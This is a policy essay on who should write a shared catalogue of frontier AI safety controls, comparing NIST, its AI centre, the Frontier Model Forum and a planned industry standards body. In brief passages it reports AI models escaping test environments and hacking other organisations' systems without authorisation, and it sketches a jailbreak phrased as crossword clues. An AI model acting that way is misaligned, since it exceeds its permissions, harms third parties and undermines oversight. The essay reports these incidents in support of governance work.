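Safety controls would probably work best as a stable text with a technical annex that changes more often. For example, a control would require a filter to pass the current test, and the annex would describe that test. Anthropic's experience supports keeping the two separate. In 2024 the company stopped specifying evaluations in its policy, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one in advance.

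Whoever edits an annex can weaken a control without touching the main text. Even if the main text sets the 95% pass mark, the editors could substitute an easier test. They should therefore have to run the old and new tests on the same filters and publish how the scores compare. Some test questions would also have to stay secret, or developers could train their filters on them.

### Capability tiers and impact levels

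Developers' policies already contain something like baselines, since they define levels of dangerous capability and link each to safeguards. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The table compares three companies' tiers with the impact levels that NIST uses for SP 800-53.

| | What decides the tier | Tiers | What a tier triggers |
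|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | The harm if a system lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability | Low, moderate and high | A list of controls |
| OpenAI | What a model can do in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | High and Critical | At High, safeguards that differ by subject; at Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards |
| Google | What a model can do in weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, and AI research and misalignment | Tracked and Critical Capability Levels | Security that Google judges adequate, with recommended levels for some tiers, and a process for judging other safeguards |
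| Anthropic | What a model can do and, for sabotage by AI, how much people rely on it | Four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage and one for automated research | A recommended argument that the risk is low, and the company's own planned measures |

NIST gives a whole system one overall rating, while OpenAI rates a model separately on each subject. A model rated High only for self-improvement needs security controls but no safeguards against misuse. One rated High for cybersecurity needs both, and OpenAI also requires safeguards against misaligned behaviour before using it widely inside the company. A catalogue could direct effort to the actual danger in the same way, by setting a separate baseline for each kind of capability, but this would require more tests and more borderline decisions.

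Those decisions are harder than rating impact. An organisation usually knows what information its payroll system holds, but a developer has to discover what a new model can do. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in its forthcoming model Astra. A baseline tied to capability therefore needs a rule for cases of doubt. The cautious rule would be to treat the model as having crossed the threshold until there is better evidence.

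In its tiers, Google specifies graded levels of security against theft, but only a process for safeguards such as monitoring, which it considers more dependent on the particular capability. Schuett and colleagues' ranking also has more specific requirements for security than for preventing misuse. Google has since raised its security standard for misuse risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* sets the new level at RAND's second level plus protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. However, Google can accept less than the recommended level if it judges its security adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models. An assessor who knew only the tier could not tell which protections were in place.

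Anthropic has moved furthest from fixed lists. Its first policy, in 2023, used "AI Safety Levels" modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic made the required safeguards less prescriptive in 2024 and rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company now considers lists of controls for future levels "overly rigid" and prefers to say what a developer should be able to argue about the risk.

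This is important evidence against a very detailed catalogue, because it comes from a company that tried detailed requirements. But companies also have an interest in flexible rules. Anthropic's 2023 policy required evaluations every three months, and the company once finished them three days late. It said the delay had improved the evaluations, and then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The change may well have been sensible, but outsiders could judge it only because the original rule had set a specific interval.

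Anthropic also concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment, and hopes to make its recommendations for the industry more specific. It still uses safety levels to describe the protections on its existing models. A catalogue could similarly set detailed controls for capabilities that models already have and specify only outcomes for those they may gain later.

Common tiers would require common definitions, but not identical policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI-evaluation non-profit METR, found rules on accountability and policy updates at 12 companies. Only eight had conditions for halting development, and seven covered how to bring out a model's full capabilities in tests. Unless policies cover how to do this, two companies could use the same threshold and still put equally capable models in different tiers.

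### Model, product, company or building?

A control also has to say what it applies to. An assessor who examines "the model" may be looking at the wrong thing, since controls against the same risk can work in different places:

- **The model:** training it to refuse harmful requests changes the weights, so the effect goes wherever they go.
- **The deployed system:** a filter protects only the products that run it.
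- **The company:** a rule on who may approve a release can cover every model the company makes.
- **The data centre:** locks, guards and network limits protect whatever the building contains.

A model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another. Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters, and notes that a company's internal tools may have fewer restrictions than its public products. Google requires misuse safeguards to reduce risk to an acceptable level before external deployment, but not before internal use. If a developer publishes a model's weights, a filter on its website gives no protection when someone runs a copy elsewhere.

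Safety controls are usually best assessed for a deployed system, meaning a particular version of a model together with its filters, tools and permitted users. The assessment must also keep up with changes to that system. NIST warns that minor changes to a predictive system's configuration can significantly alter the model's behaviour. Google decides whether a later version of a model needs a full reassessment by looking for meaningful new capabilities.

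Reassessing every control for each product would waste effort. NIST's outline allows an AI system to use access controls that already cover the whole organisation, and assumes that the underlying computer system supplies some basic controls. A frontier developer could have its staff vetting assessed once and cite the result for every model. But it should not reuse an assessment of one data centre's physical security for models trained in rented buildings that the assessor has never visited. Each catalogue entry should therefore specify the unit to be assessed and which other systems can rely on that assessment.

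### Recording whether a control works

An assessor can confirm that a filter is running without learning whether it stops anyone. The catalogue should therefore record the evidence for each control separately from the evidence that a developer has installed it. A simple scale might look like this; the grades are the author's own illustration:

| Grade | Evidence that the control works | Example |
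|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasoning or expert opinion | A slow network connection to stop state hackers from copying weights |
| 2 | The developer's own tests | A new filter that blocks the tricks its makers know about |
| 3 | Attacks by independent experts on the product as released | A filter that outside experts have failed to beat after months of trying |
| 4 | Losses or incidents in real use | Limits on administrator rights, which go with fewer insurance claims and reported incidents |

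A grade would need a record of who attacked the control, which version they attacked, when, and how often they succeeded. For filters, the record should also show how many legitimate requests were blocked, because a filter that refuses every question about biology would stop all the attacks but be useless to a hospital.

The catalogue should grade important combinations of controls as well as single controls. The Frontier Model Forum says that individual tests help to locate a weakness, while combined tests can reveal problems that appear only when the parts work together. Combined tests would also show whether two filters miss the same attacks.

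A baseline should not be limited to controls with the highest grade, because that would exclude most defences against state hackers, which rest largely on expert judgement. A cheap control against a severe risk may deserve a place on expert opinion alone, provided that the catalogue records this and sets a review date. A grade should also lapse when the developer changes the filter or the model behind it.

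Someone has to award the grades, and developers have an obvious interest in high ones. Anthropic plans to have outsiders review some of its risk reports and publish their conclusions, and says the reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. But it is treating the reviews as an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for them.

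## Should NIST build it?

NIST is the best candidate to write the security half of the catalogue because that would extend work it already does. It is less clear whether NIST should write the safety half. Its centre for frontier AI has testing agreements with leading developers, but it has only $10 million a year, no permanent head and no duties written into law.

### What NIST brings to the job

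NIST published the first SP 800-53 in 2005 and has maintained it under four presidents. Its staff have long experience numbering controls, withdrawing old ones and writing procedures for assessors. Federal agencies, their contractors and FedRAMP's assessors already know the format, so they could use a frontier AI catalogue written in it without much retraining.

NIST also lets anyone comment on its drafts. According to The National Law Review's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft of Cyber AI Profile* (2026), the public had 45 days to respond to that draft. A university or civil society group can use this time to object to a control or ask for a new one, even when every developer disagrees. NIST's finished documents are free, whereas ISO sells its standards.

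Because NIST has no regulatory power, a developer can tell it about a failed safeguard without reporting itself to the agency that would impose the fine. The same lack of power also means NIST cannot make developers answer its questions or adopt anything it publishes.

Another advantage is that NIST can draw on classified information. Foreign intelligence services are among the main threats to model weights, and much of what the US government knows about them is classified. Defence and intelligence officials worked with NIST on SP 800-53 through a joint task force, so their knowledge could shape a public document. Companies can adopt the resulting controls without seeing the classified reports that prompted them. NIST took the same approach to the practices on AI agents that it published with the NSA and CISA in October 2026.

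This access is less complete for frontier AI. Khan (2026) points out that tests of AI models would need clearances and data-sharing arrangements that do not yet exist in usable form. Khan's commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, responds to an OpenAI proposal of the same name.

### One framework finished, one draft stalled

NIST has already written a major AI document at Congress's direction. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 gave NIST two years from 1 January 2021 to work with public and private organisations on a voluntary risk framework. NIST published the AI RMF on 26 January 2023, less than four weeks late. Drafting and consultation took 18 months, a process that Ee and colleagues admired.

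The AI RMF is an encouraging precedent, but it was an easier task than a control catalogue would be. Its outcomes are so general that a bank, a hospital and an AI developer could all accept them. NIST did not have to decide how many people may read a model's weights or how soon a developer must block a new jailbreak, which are the kinds of questions companies would fight over.

NIST's guidance on misuse is a tougher test. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, known as AI 800-1, deals with general-purpose models that could also help with weapons or cyberattacks. It covers much of what SP 800-53 leaves out, from anticipating misuse before a model exists to responding to it after release. NIST published a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, days before the change of administration. Almost two years later, NIST's list of AI centre publications includes the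 second draft but no final version. The new administration's priorities may explain the delay.

Meanwhile, NIST has started several other documents that a catalogue could use:

| Document | Subject | What NIST has published |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | Managing AI risk in general | Final version, January 2023 |
| AI 800-1 | Misuse of powerful models | Second draft, January 2025 |
| Cyber AI Profile | Cybersecurity outcomes for AI | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
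| AI 800-2 | Automated benchmark tests of language models | First draft, with comments until 31 March 2026 |
| SP 800-239 | Security of AI data centres | First draft, with comments until 25 September 2026 |
| Key practices on incidents | Agents that act without instruction | Published with the NSA and CISA, October 2026 |
| SP 2400-801 | Measuring uplift, or how much a model adds to what people can do | Draft, with comments until 22 February 2027 |

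Much of this work concerns how to test models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced AI 800-2, said that consistent practices for valid and reproducible tests were "only beginning to emerge". SP 2400-801 is the most relevant to safety controls, since some of those controls would apply only above a measured level of uplift.

NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* invited comments on SP 800-239, which approaches AI data centre security through high-performance computing. The draft could supply material on physical and network security. Together, these drafts cover several of the shared catalogue's subjects, though none of them is itself a catalogue.

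### The AI centre inside NIST

The Commerce Department, which oversees NIST, founded the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The institute has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since this autumn.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out its remit. The centre is to:

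- develop guidelines and best practices, with the rest of NIST, for measuring and improving the security of AI systems
- help industry to develop voluntary standards
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for risks to national security
- assess foreign AI systems, including possible backdoors
- represent US interests abroad.

The first task is broad enough to include writing controls, but the remit does not mention a catalogue. The centre's role on standards is to assist. Its February 2026 initiative on AI agents likewise aimed to facilitate "industry-led development" of standards, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The clearest formal assignment concerns incidents. A slide in Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026) quotes the administration's AI Action Plan, which calls for NIST, including the centre, to work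 with industry to bring AI into standards and response frameworks.

Under its remit, the centre must also focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This focus suits controls on misuse better than it suits controls against a model escaping its developer, though the October practices show that the centre can work on that problem too.

SP 800-53 comes from a different part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, which also runs COSIS. NIST (2026) presented the laboratory and the centre as separate AI programmes in a March briefing. A proposal that "NIST" should write the catalogue could therefore mean either office. The laboratory knows how to write controls, and the centre knows more about how frontier models behave and how their safeguards fail. The two offices can work together, as Raunak from the laboratory and Cihon from the centre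 have shown.

The centre learns about models mainly through testing agreements, which give it access before release. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. This access would help in writing safety controls, because someone who has spent weeks breaking filters knows more about them than someone who has only read the developers' descriptions. But the agreements are voluntary, and a company that disliked a draft control could become less cooperative.

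The centre has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the administration chose a former Anthropic researcher as director, then reversed the decision within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's own director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The centre still had no permanent leader in November, according to an Associated Press report (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*).

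### What the June executive order gives NIST

NIST has a minor part in Executive Order 14409, the main federal order on the most advanced models, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), puts the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of frontier models. They must consult several others, including the Commerce Secretary acting through NIST's director.

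The three agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities, including a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". In the same period, they had to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The NSA's director decides which models are covered and must first consult several officials named in the order, but NIST's director is not one of them.

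NIST could have had an even smaller role. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found that the White House added the Commerce Secretary, who oversees NIST, to the list of people to consult only after a May draft had left the Secretary out. That draft also allowed 90 days of access instead of 30, while some in the industry wanted 14.

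The order does not assign anyone to list the safeguards a developer should have. It subjects the government's access to "appropriate" requirements on cybersecurity and insider risk, but leaves the agencies to decide what is appropriate. A catalogue could supply specific controls, such as limits on who in government may handle the model and deadlines for ending their access afterwards. The order also rules out using its framework to create mandatory licensing, so a NIST catalogue would fit this policy only as voluntary guidance.

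The expertise on hacking is moving to the NSA, which affects who should write the catalogue. The NSA could help NIST write controls against foreign spies. But NSA staff probably know less about biological misuse, and if they wrote the catalogue alone, developers and the public might see less of the reasoning behind each control.

### Would NIST be too slow?

NIST's record on speed is mixed. AI 800-1 has been in draft for more than two years, and the COSIS overlays have missed their first target dates. At that pace, NIST could publish a control for a type of filter that developers had already replaced.

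The October practices came faster, about five months after the workshop on AI incidents, but they covered only one problem and left some hard questions for later. This suggests that NIST should publish a catalogue in parts, starting with weight security, where RAND and the SL5 Task Force have done much of the groundwork. Waiting for a complete catalogue would delay useful controls until people agreed on the least settled ones.

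An industry body might be quicker because it has fewer people to consult, but some of NIST's delay is useful. During a comment period, a hospital might find that a proposed filter would block its researchers, or a small developer might find that it could not afford to have two approvers available at all hours.

### What $10 million would pay for

The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies a British budget of around $80 million. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, recommends a staff of 184 and wants at least $84 million a year, which would roughly match the British budget. It also cites the America First Policy Institute's recommendation of $50 million to $100 million.

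IFP's figures imply a cost of about $457,000 per employee, including equipment and other costs. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 22 people. A team of 15 working full-time on the catalogue would cost nearly $7 million, more than two-thirds of the present budget but only about 8% of the budget that IFP wants. These are rough estimates, and some of the work would fall to the Information Technology Laboratory, which has its own staff. Still, at its present size, the centre could not take on most of a catalogue without giving up much of its testing.

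More money would not solve everything. Khan notes that the scarcest resource is people with the right expertise, and AI companies can pay them much more than the government can. OpenAI has proposed using the faster hiring rules that Congress allowed for the CHIPS semiconductor programme, but Khan points out that those rules shorten the hiring process without closing the pay gap.

Partnerships can make a small budget go further. In October 2026, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reported on DualChem, a test to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. Scale AI, which published the test, also sells data and services to AI developers. Such a partnership brings in expertise the centre lacks, but it gives a company with customers in the industry some influence over what counts as dangerous.

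### Relying on the companies for knowledge

Whoever writes the catalogue will need help from the developers, whose engineers know which filters failed last month and how many employees really need access to the weights. NIST needed less outside help with SP 800-53. The government does not train frontier models, but it ran many of the systems that SP 800-53's controls would protect, and its own administrators knew how they worked.

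Khan argues that "a neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime," and proposes controlling how industry contributes. NIST would publish its methods, have independent experts validate them and keep the final say over the text. Otherwise, a government label could give undeserved authority to the companies' preferences.

The same danger applies to individual controls. Suppose developers say they need a week to repair a filter after someone finds a way around it. NIST could accept that figure, or it could first ask how long past repairs took at each company, have its own testers time a few, and publish the anonymised results. Outsiders could then judge whether developers need the full week or just prefer to have it.

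IFP would go further and place the centre's staff inside the companies, where they could see major research projects and how the companies manage risk. That would produce better information than a questionnaire, but staff could also come to see the problem as the companies do, or hope to work for them. Khan thinks it is nearly unavoidable that people will move between the centre and the companies, because so few people elsewhere have the expertise. Khan therefore wants cooling-off periods and rules that keep staff away from decisions about former employers.

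### Changes of government

The most serious doubt about NIST is political. In 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the renamed centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick also complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (quoted in Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Before that statement, Fortune (2025) published warnings that reported staff cuts could badly damage the institute, though neither NIST nor the Commerce Department had confirmed the cuts.

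Political pressure has affected NIST's documents as well as its staff. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the AI RMF. Another administration could put them back. A developer that has spent a year building its procedures around a document will be reluctant to rebuild them each time the administration changes.

There are newer worries about independence. After the June order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's leaders had recently been asked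 to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared the White House would soften or hide findings to please the industry. Others thought the closer connection could bring the centre more influence and money.

NIST continued to publish guidance after the reported pause, including the incident practices and the draft on measuring uplift, and a catalogue would also be guidance. Guidance may be safer politically than test results because it doesn't embarrass a particular company just before a product launch. But a control can be expensive enough that a company lobbies against it. The public could see that a control had disappeared from a published draft and ask why, but they might never know about one that the White House removed before the first draft came out.

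SP 800-53 gives some reason for optimism. It has survived several changes of government, perhaps because technical controls, such as those on administrator accounts, are rarely a political issue. COSIS has also survived, with little changed except its name. Controls on model weights should be similarly safe, since both parties want to keep American technology from foreign spies. Controls that could delay a release are more likely to be dropped, because an administration that wants to speed up AI may see them as a form of regulation.

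### An American agency and a worldwide technology

NIST works for the US government, and its centre's remit is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to work for "U.S. dominance" of international standards. If the catalogue lacked a control, a European regulator would have reason to wonder whether NIST had left it out because it did not work or because it would cost American companies money.

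This is a smaller problem for weight security, where the main developers are American and other governments can copy useful controls for free. The centre also works with Britain's AI Security Institute and has tested models with it. It would be much harder to win over Chinese developers, whose models the centre examines for the US government as products of a rival. A NIST catalogue could set a national standard, the kind California's and New York's laws refer to, but other countries would need their own reasons to adopt it.

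### OpenAI and Microsoft want government standards

Several companies now support a strong government role. Their proposals differ most over what happens after a bad test.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes that Congress make the centre permanent and fund it adequately to develop safety standards, certify outside assessors and test models. Once the centre was ready, the most capable models would have to undergo its tests before public release. The centre could recommend safeguards but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress would also override state laws on the same risks.

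A catalogue would fill two gaps in this plan. OpenAI wants companies to protect unreleased weights against hackers and insiders, but describes this requirement in one sentence. It also wants annual outside audits based on "common standards". Someone would have to write those standards before an auditor could tell whether a company had met them.

Khan's main criticism is that Congress could override the state laws in a day, while the centre would need years to develop the tests and standards meant to replace them. In the meantime, California's law would no longer apply and the federal system would not yet work. The rule on deadlines makes this worse, since an understaffed centre that missed a deadline would automatically let models through. Khan suggests extending the deadline for a limited time instead.

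Khan also questions the plan to certify private assessors. FedRAMP needs them because it deals with so many cloud services, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government staff could assess those developers directly, perhaps sooner, and no assessor would depend on a developer for its fee. But the centre would then be writing standards, testing models and inspecting companies with the same few experts. Leaving the controls to the Information Technology Laboratory would ease that strain, and the people who judge a company would not have written the rules they apply.

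Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) also calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Governments would set standards for safety and robustness, building on existing industry practice but keeping authority over the requirements. Microsoft goes further than OpenAI because it wants test results to inform decisions about what may proceed, and wants laws that let governments impose conditions on deployment or restrict access to computing power where necessary.

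Some of Microsoft's proposals would need little work to become controls. The company wants every AI agent to have its own identity, an accountable owner, a defined purpose and only the permissions its task requires. For high-risk systems, it also wants a "safety brake", controlled from outside the system, that can pause or shut down unauthorised activity. NIST could turn the brake into a control by specifying who operates it, how quickly it must work and how often the developer must test it.

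Anthropic has proposed the strongest government role of the three. According to Khan, it wants a testing regime like the Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse a deployment that failed testing.

Companies have their own reasons to prefer federal standards, including relief from differing state laws. Their support is still useful evidence that the industry would not unite against a government author. It is weaker evidence that they would accept strict controls, because standards are easier to support before they are written.

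### What IFP and Congress would add

IFP comes closer to describing a catalogue, although its main concern is AI that automates AI research. It wants the centre to write guidelines on that risk, with public input from developers, chip companies and independent evaluators. The guidelines would include risk thresholds, the required level of human oversight, preferred security techniques and specifications for monitoring agents. IFP does not expect companies to follow them exactly, and thinks much of their value is in making government and industry plan ahead.

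It also calls for the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, the centre and federally funded research organisations to agree on security guidelines for model weights and test them in a government facility. There, government hackers could attack a network protected by the proposed controls, and NIST could record which ones stopped them. The results would be better evidence than expert opinion, which is the basis for the strictest controls today.

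IFP wants future executive orders to make the Commerce Department the lead agency on frontier AI, which would reverse the arrangement in the June order. That would give NIST more influence, but a later president could change it again. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that CAISI's responsibilities are not written into law and that extra funding might not give it the authority it needs.

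Members of Congress have proposed several relevant bills. Representatives Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, which Khan reads as implying about $100 million a year for the centre. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would also cover models that companies use only internally.

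Incident reports would help NIST see which safeguards fail in practice. But a duty to report would not by itself produce a catalogue, and neither would a larger budget, which CAISI might reasonably spend on testing. The law behind the AI RMF is a better model. Congress asked for a specific document, named the agency responsible and set a deadline, and NIST delivered it almost on time. A similar law for the catalogue could assign the controls to the Information Technology Laboratory and the tests to CAISI, fund each separately, and require public drafts. A later administration could still underfund the project, but could not cancel it without Congress.

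## Should the AI companies build it themselves?

AI companies are the best source of material for the safety half of the catalogue, but a poor choice as its only author. They know more than anyone else about how their models fail, and they can revise a document quickly. But if they wrote it alone, they would be deciding how much work to give themselves. As of December 2026, the companies have three joint efforts under way or planned, and none combines a common list of controls with a way to make developers follow it.

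### What the companies know

A developer often sees an attack on its model before anyone else. Suppose someone discovers that a model will answer forbidden questions if they are written as crossword clues. The developer's staff could find the trick in their logs the same day, test a fix overnight, and learn by the end of the week whether the fix also blocks real crosswords. NIST might first hear of the trick months later, in a comment on a draft.

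Developers are also well placed to study harm that their models do without being asked. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. Each company could search its own records for the safeguard that failed, while outsiders mostly had to rely on what the company published.

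Some of this knowledge has already gone into shared tools. Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) helped to write a common scale for rating how serious it is when someone gets past a model's safeguards against cyberattacks. In the FMF's announcement, Amazon said the industry had previously had no agreed method. A catalogue would need such a scale for any control with a repair deadline, since a trick that yields a working attack on a power station deserves a faster response than one that yields crude language.

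Industry bodies can also publish quickly. The FMF issued four technical reports on safety frameworks in 2025, while NIST has spent more than a year on its COSIS overlays without finishing a full draft. This comparison somewhat overstates the FMF's advantage, because it is easier to describe what six companies do than to write controls that anyone may adopt or comment on.

However, each company mainly knows about its own failures. Members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed an agreement in March 2025 to share some of that knowledge, and the FMF's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) calls the agreement the first of its kind. It covers vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats such as likely attackers, and dangerous capabilities. This information would help with a catalogue's index of threats. To choose the controls, an author would also need to know which defences each company had tried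 and how well they had worked.

Knowing about a problem doesn't guarantee that a company will act on it, either. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the people who knew most about the risk did not decide how to respond to it. An industry catalogue could have the same problem if the companies' executives, rather than their engineers, decided what it said.

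### The Frontier Model Forum

The FMF's founders promised something close to a catalogue. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, less than three months before Ee and colleagues published their proposal. The companies said the FMF would develop a "public library of solutions" to support best practices and standards (Google's *Frontier Model Forum*). It has since published a good deal of guidance, but no numbered list of controls.

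Amazon and Meta later joined the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF). The FMF's home page names only the founders, but its *Membership* page lists all six companies, and its 2025 annual report shows one board member from each. Members must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety, and intend to contribute to the FMF's work. The criteria do not include adopting the practices the FMF publishes.

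The FMF now uses a looser definition of a frontier model for membership than the one Ee and colleagues quoted in 2023. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, the model has to outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer six months behind the leaders could therefore qualify. If such developers joined, the FMF would be a more plausible author of a catalogue for the whole industry.

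The member companies fund and govern the FMF. Their representatives make up its board, and at least four of the six on the 2025 board had job titles in policy or public affairs. Outside experts take part in some working groups but have no seats on the board. The FMF is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for business associations, though it says it does not lobby.

The FMF's operating revenue was only $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. At the cost per employee that IFP assumed for the government's AI centre, $3 million would pay for six or seven people, and a team of 15 working on a catalogue would cost more than twice the FMF's whole revenue. The FMF's members could easily pay for such a team. Basu notes reports that OpenAI alone was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding, or 10,000 times the FMF's 2025 revenue.

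The Frontier Model Forum's *Updates* page lists five workstreams: AI-Bio, AI-Cyber, AI-Nuclear, AI Security and Frontier Frameworks. These would give the catalogue's author useful material on weapons, hacking and the protection of models. None is specifically about agents that act without instruction, although the Forum's report on mitigations covers dangerous autonomous behaviour.

The Frontier Model Forum's publications mostly don't commit its members to anything. The Forum describes its report on capability tests as a "snapshot of current practices" and says its paper on biological thresholds sets out an emerging consensus. A member can help write such a paper and then do something else without breaking a promise. The companies did sign the information-sharing agreement, but it covers what they tell each other, not which safeguards they use.

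The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) may want to go further. Its *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page lists aims including standardised test protocols, reporting requirements and ways to test whether safeguards work. All three would be useful in a catalogue. But the FMF's formal mandate is to identify best practices and "support" the development of standards, which leaves open who should write them.

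The FMF could start by numbering the measures it already describes and publishing how many members use each one. If five of the six members required two people to approve access to model weights, for example, customers and journalists could ask each company whether it was the one that didn't. No member would have to promise anything, and the FMF could add blanks and test procedures later.

### The planned Standards Authority

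Three of the FMF's founders want a stronger body. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a new American body to test the strongest models before developers release them. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that grew out of his proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks had begun earlier.

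Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) gave the body's tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan, so they are less certain than OpenAI's own announcement. The fullest public summary is in Chinese: 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists four main tasks:

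- supporting tests by outsiders before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors.

The third task comes closest to writing a catalogue. A company that has promised to protect its model weights still has to decide who may read them, who approves access and how often somebody checks. If the Standards Authority answered those questions for every member, it would be writing controls, even if it called them something else.

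In September the companies had still not settled much of the plan, including whether the new body should run its own tests and how to divide that work with CAISI. Some members of the working group thought CAISI might have too few resources for the job. The group was considering well-known people from government, business and AI evaluation for senior posts, but had not approached all of them.

The Standards Authority would be separate from the FMF, with similar aims but a more direct role in testing and probably more power to enforce its standards. Microsoft, the FMF's other founder, is not among the three companies named in the plan. One person who had worked with the FMF doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies in response to public concern. The FMF has not finished its library, which gives some support to that doubt.

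The companies hoped to launch the Standards Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It does not appear to have launched by early December, so it could not yet take on a catalogue.

### How FINRA works, and what the plan leaves out

The three companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA is a private non-profit that regulates more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. It writes rules on matters such as how brokers advertise and handle customers' orders. It also inspects the firms and can fine, suspend or expel those that break the rules. The firms pay for it through fees.

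FINRA's authority depends on the federal government, so this is not simply an industry regulating itself. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 generally requires brokerage firms that deal with the public to join, so a firm that dislikes the rules can't simply leave and keep trading. The same statute puts FINRA under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets. The SEC reviews FINRA's rule changes, most of them after public comment, and can change the rules itself. It also inspects FINRA and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished.

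The Standards Authority has no such overseer in the reported plan:

| | FINRA | The Standards Authority, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Brokerage firms that deal with the public must join | Membership undecided, with no law requiring anyone to join |
| Who approves the rules | The SEC reviews them and can change them | The body itself |
| Who checks compliance | FINRA's own examiners | Accredited outside auditors; the body's own role in testing is undecided |
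| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion, with appeals to the SEC and the courts | Not announced |
| Federal overseer | The SEC | None |

Suppose the Standards Authority required developers to fix a serious jailbreak within 72 hours, and several members wanted to extend the deadline to a week. Its board could make the change by a vote. FINRA would have to file a comparable change with the SEC, explain it and face public comments. A developer that lost the vote could also resign and keep selling its models, whereas a broker that left FINRA would lose most of its business.

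The missing overseer also matters for funding. Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the money, so that the body could hire excellent staff and afford large-scale testing (The Straits Times). FINRA shows that an industry-funded body can still enforce its rules, but brokers have to pay whether or not they like its decisions. If three companies voluntarily provided most of the Standards Authority's budget, each could threaten to cut it by about a third.

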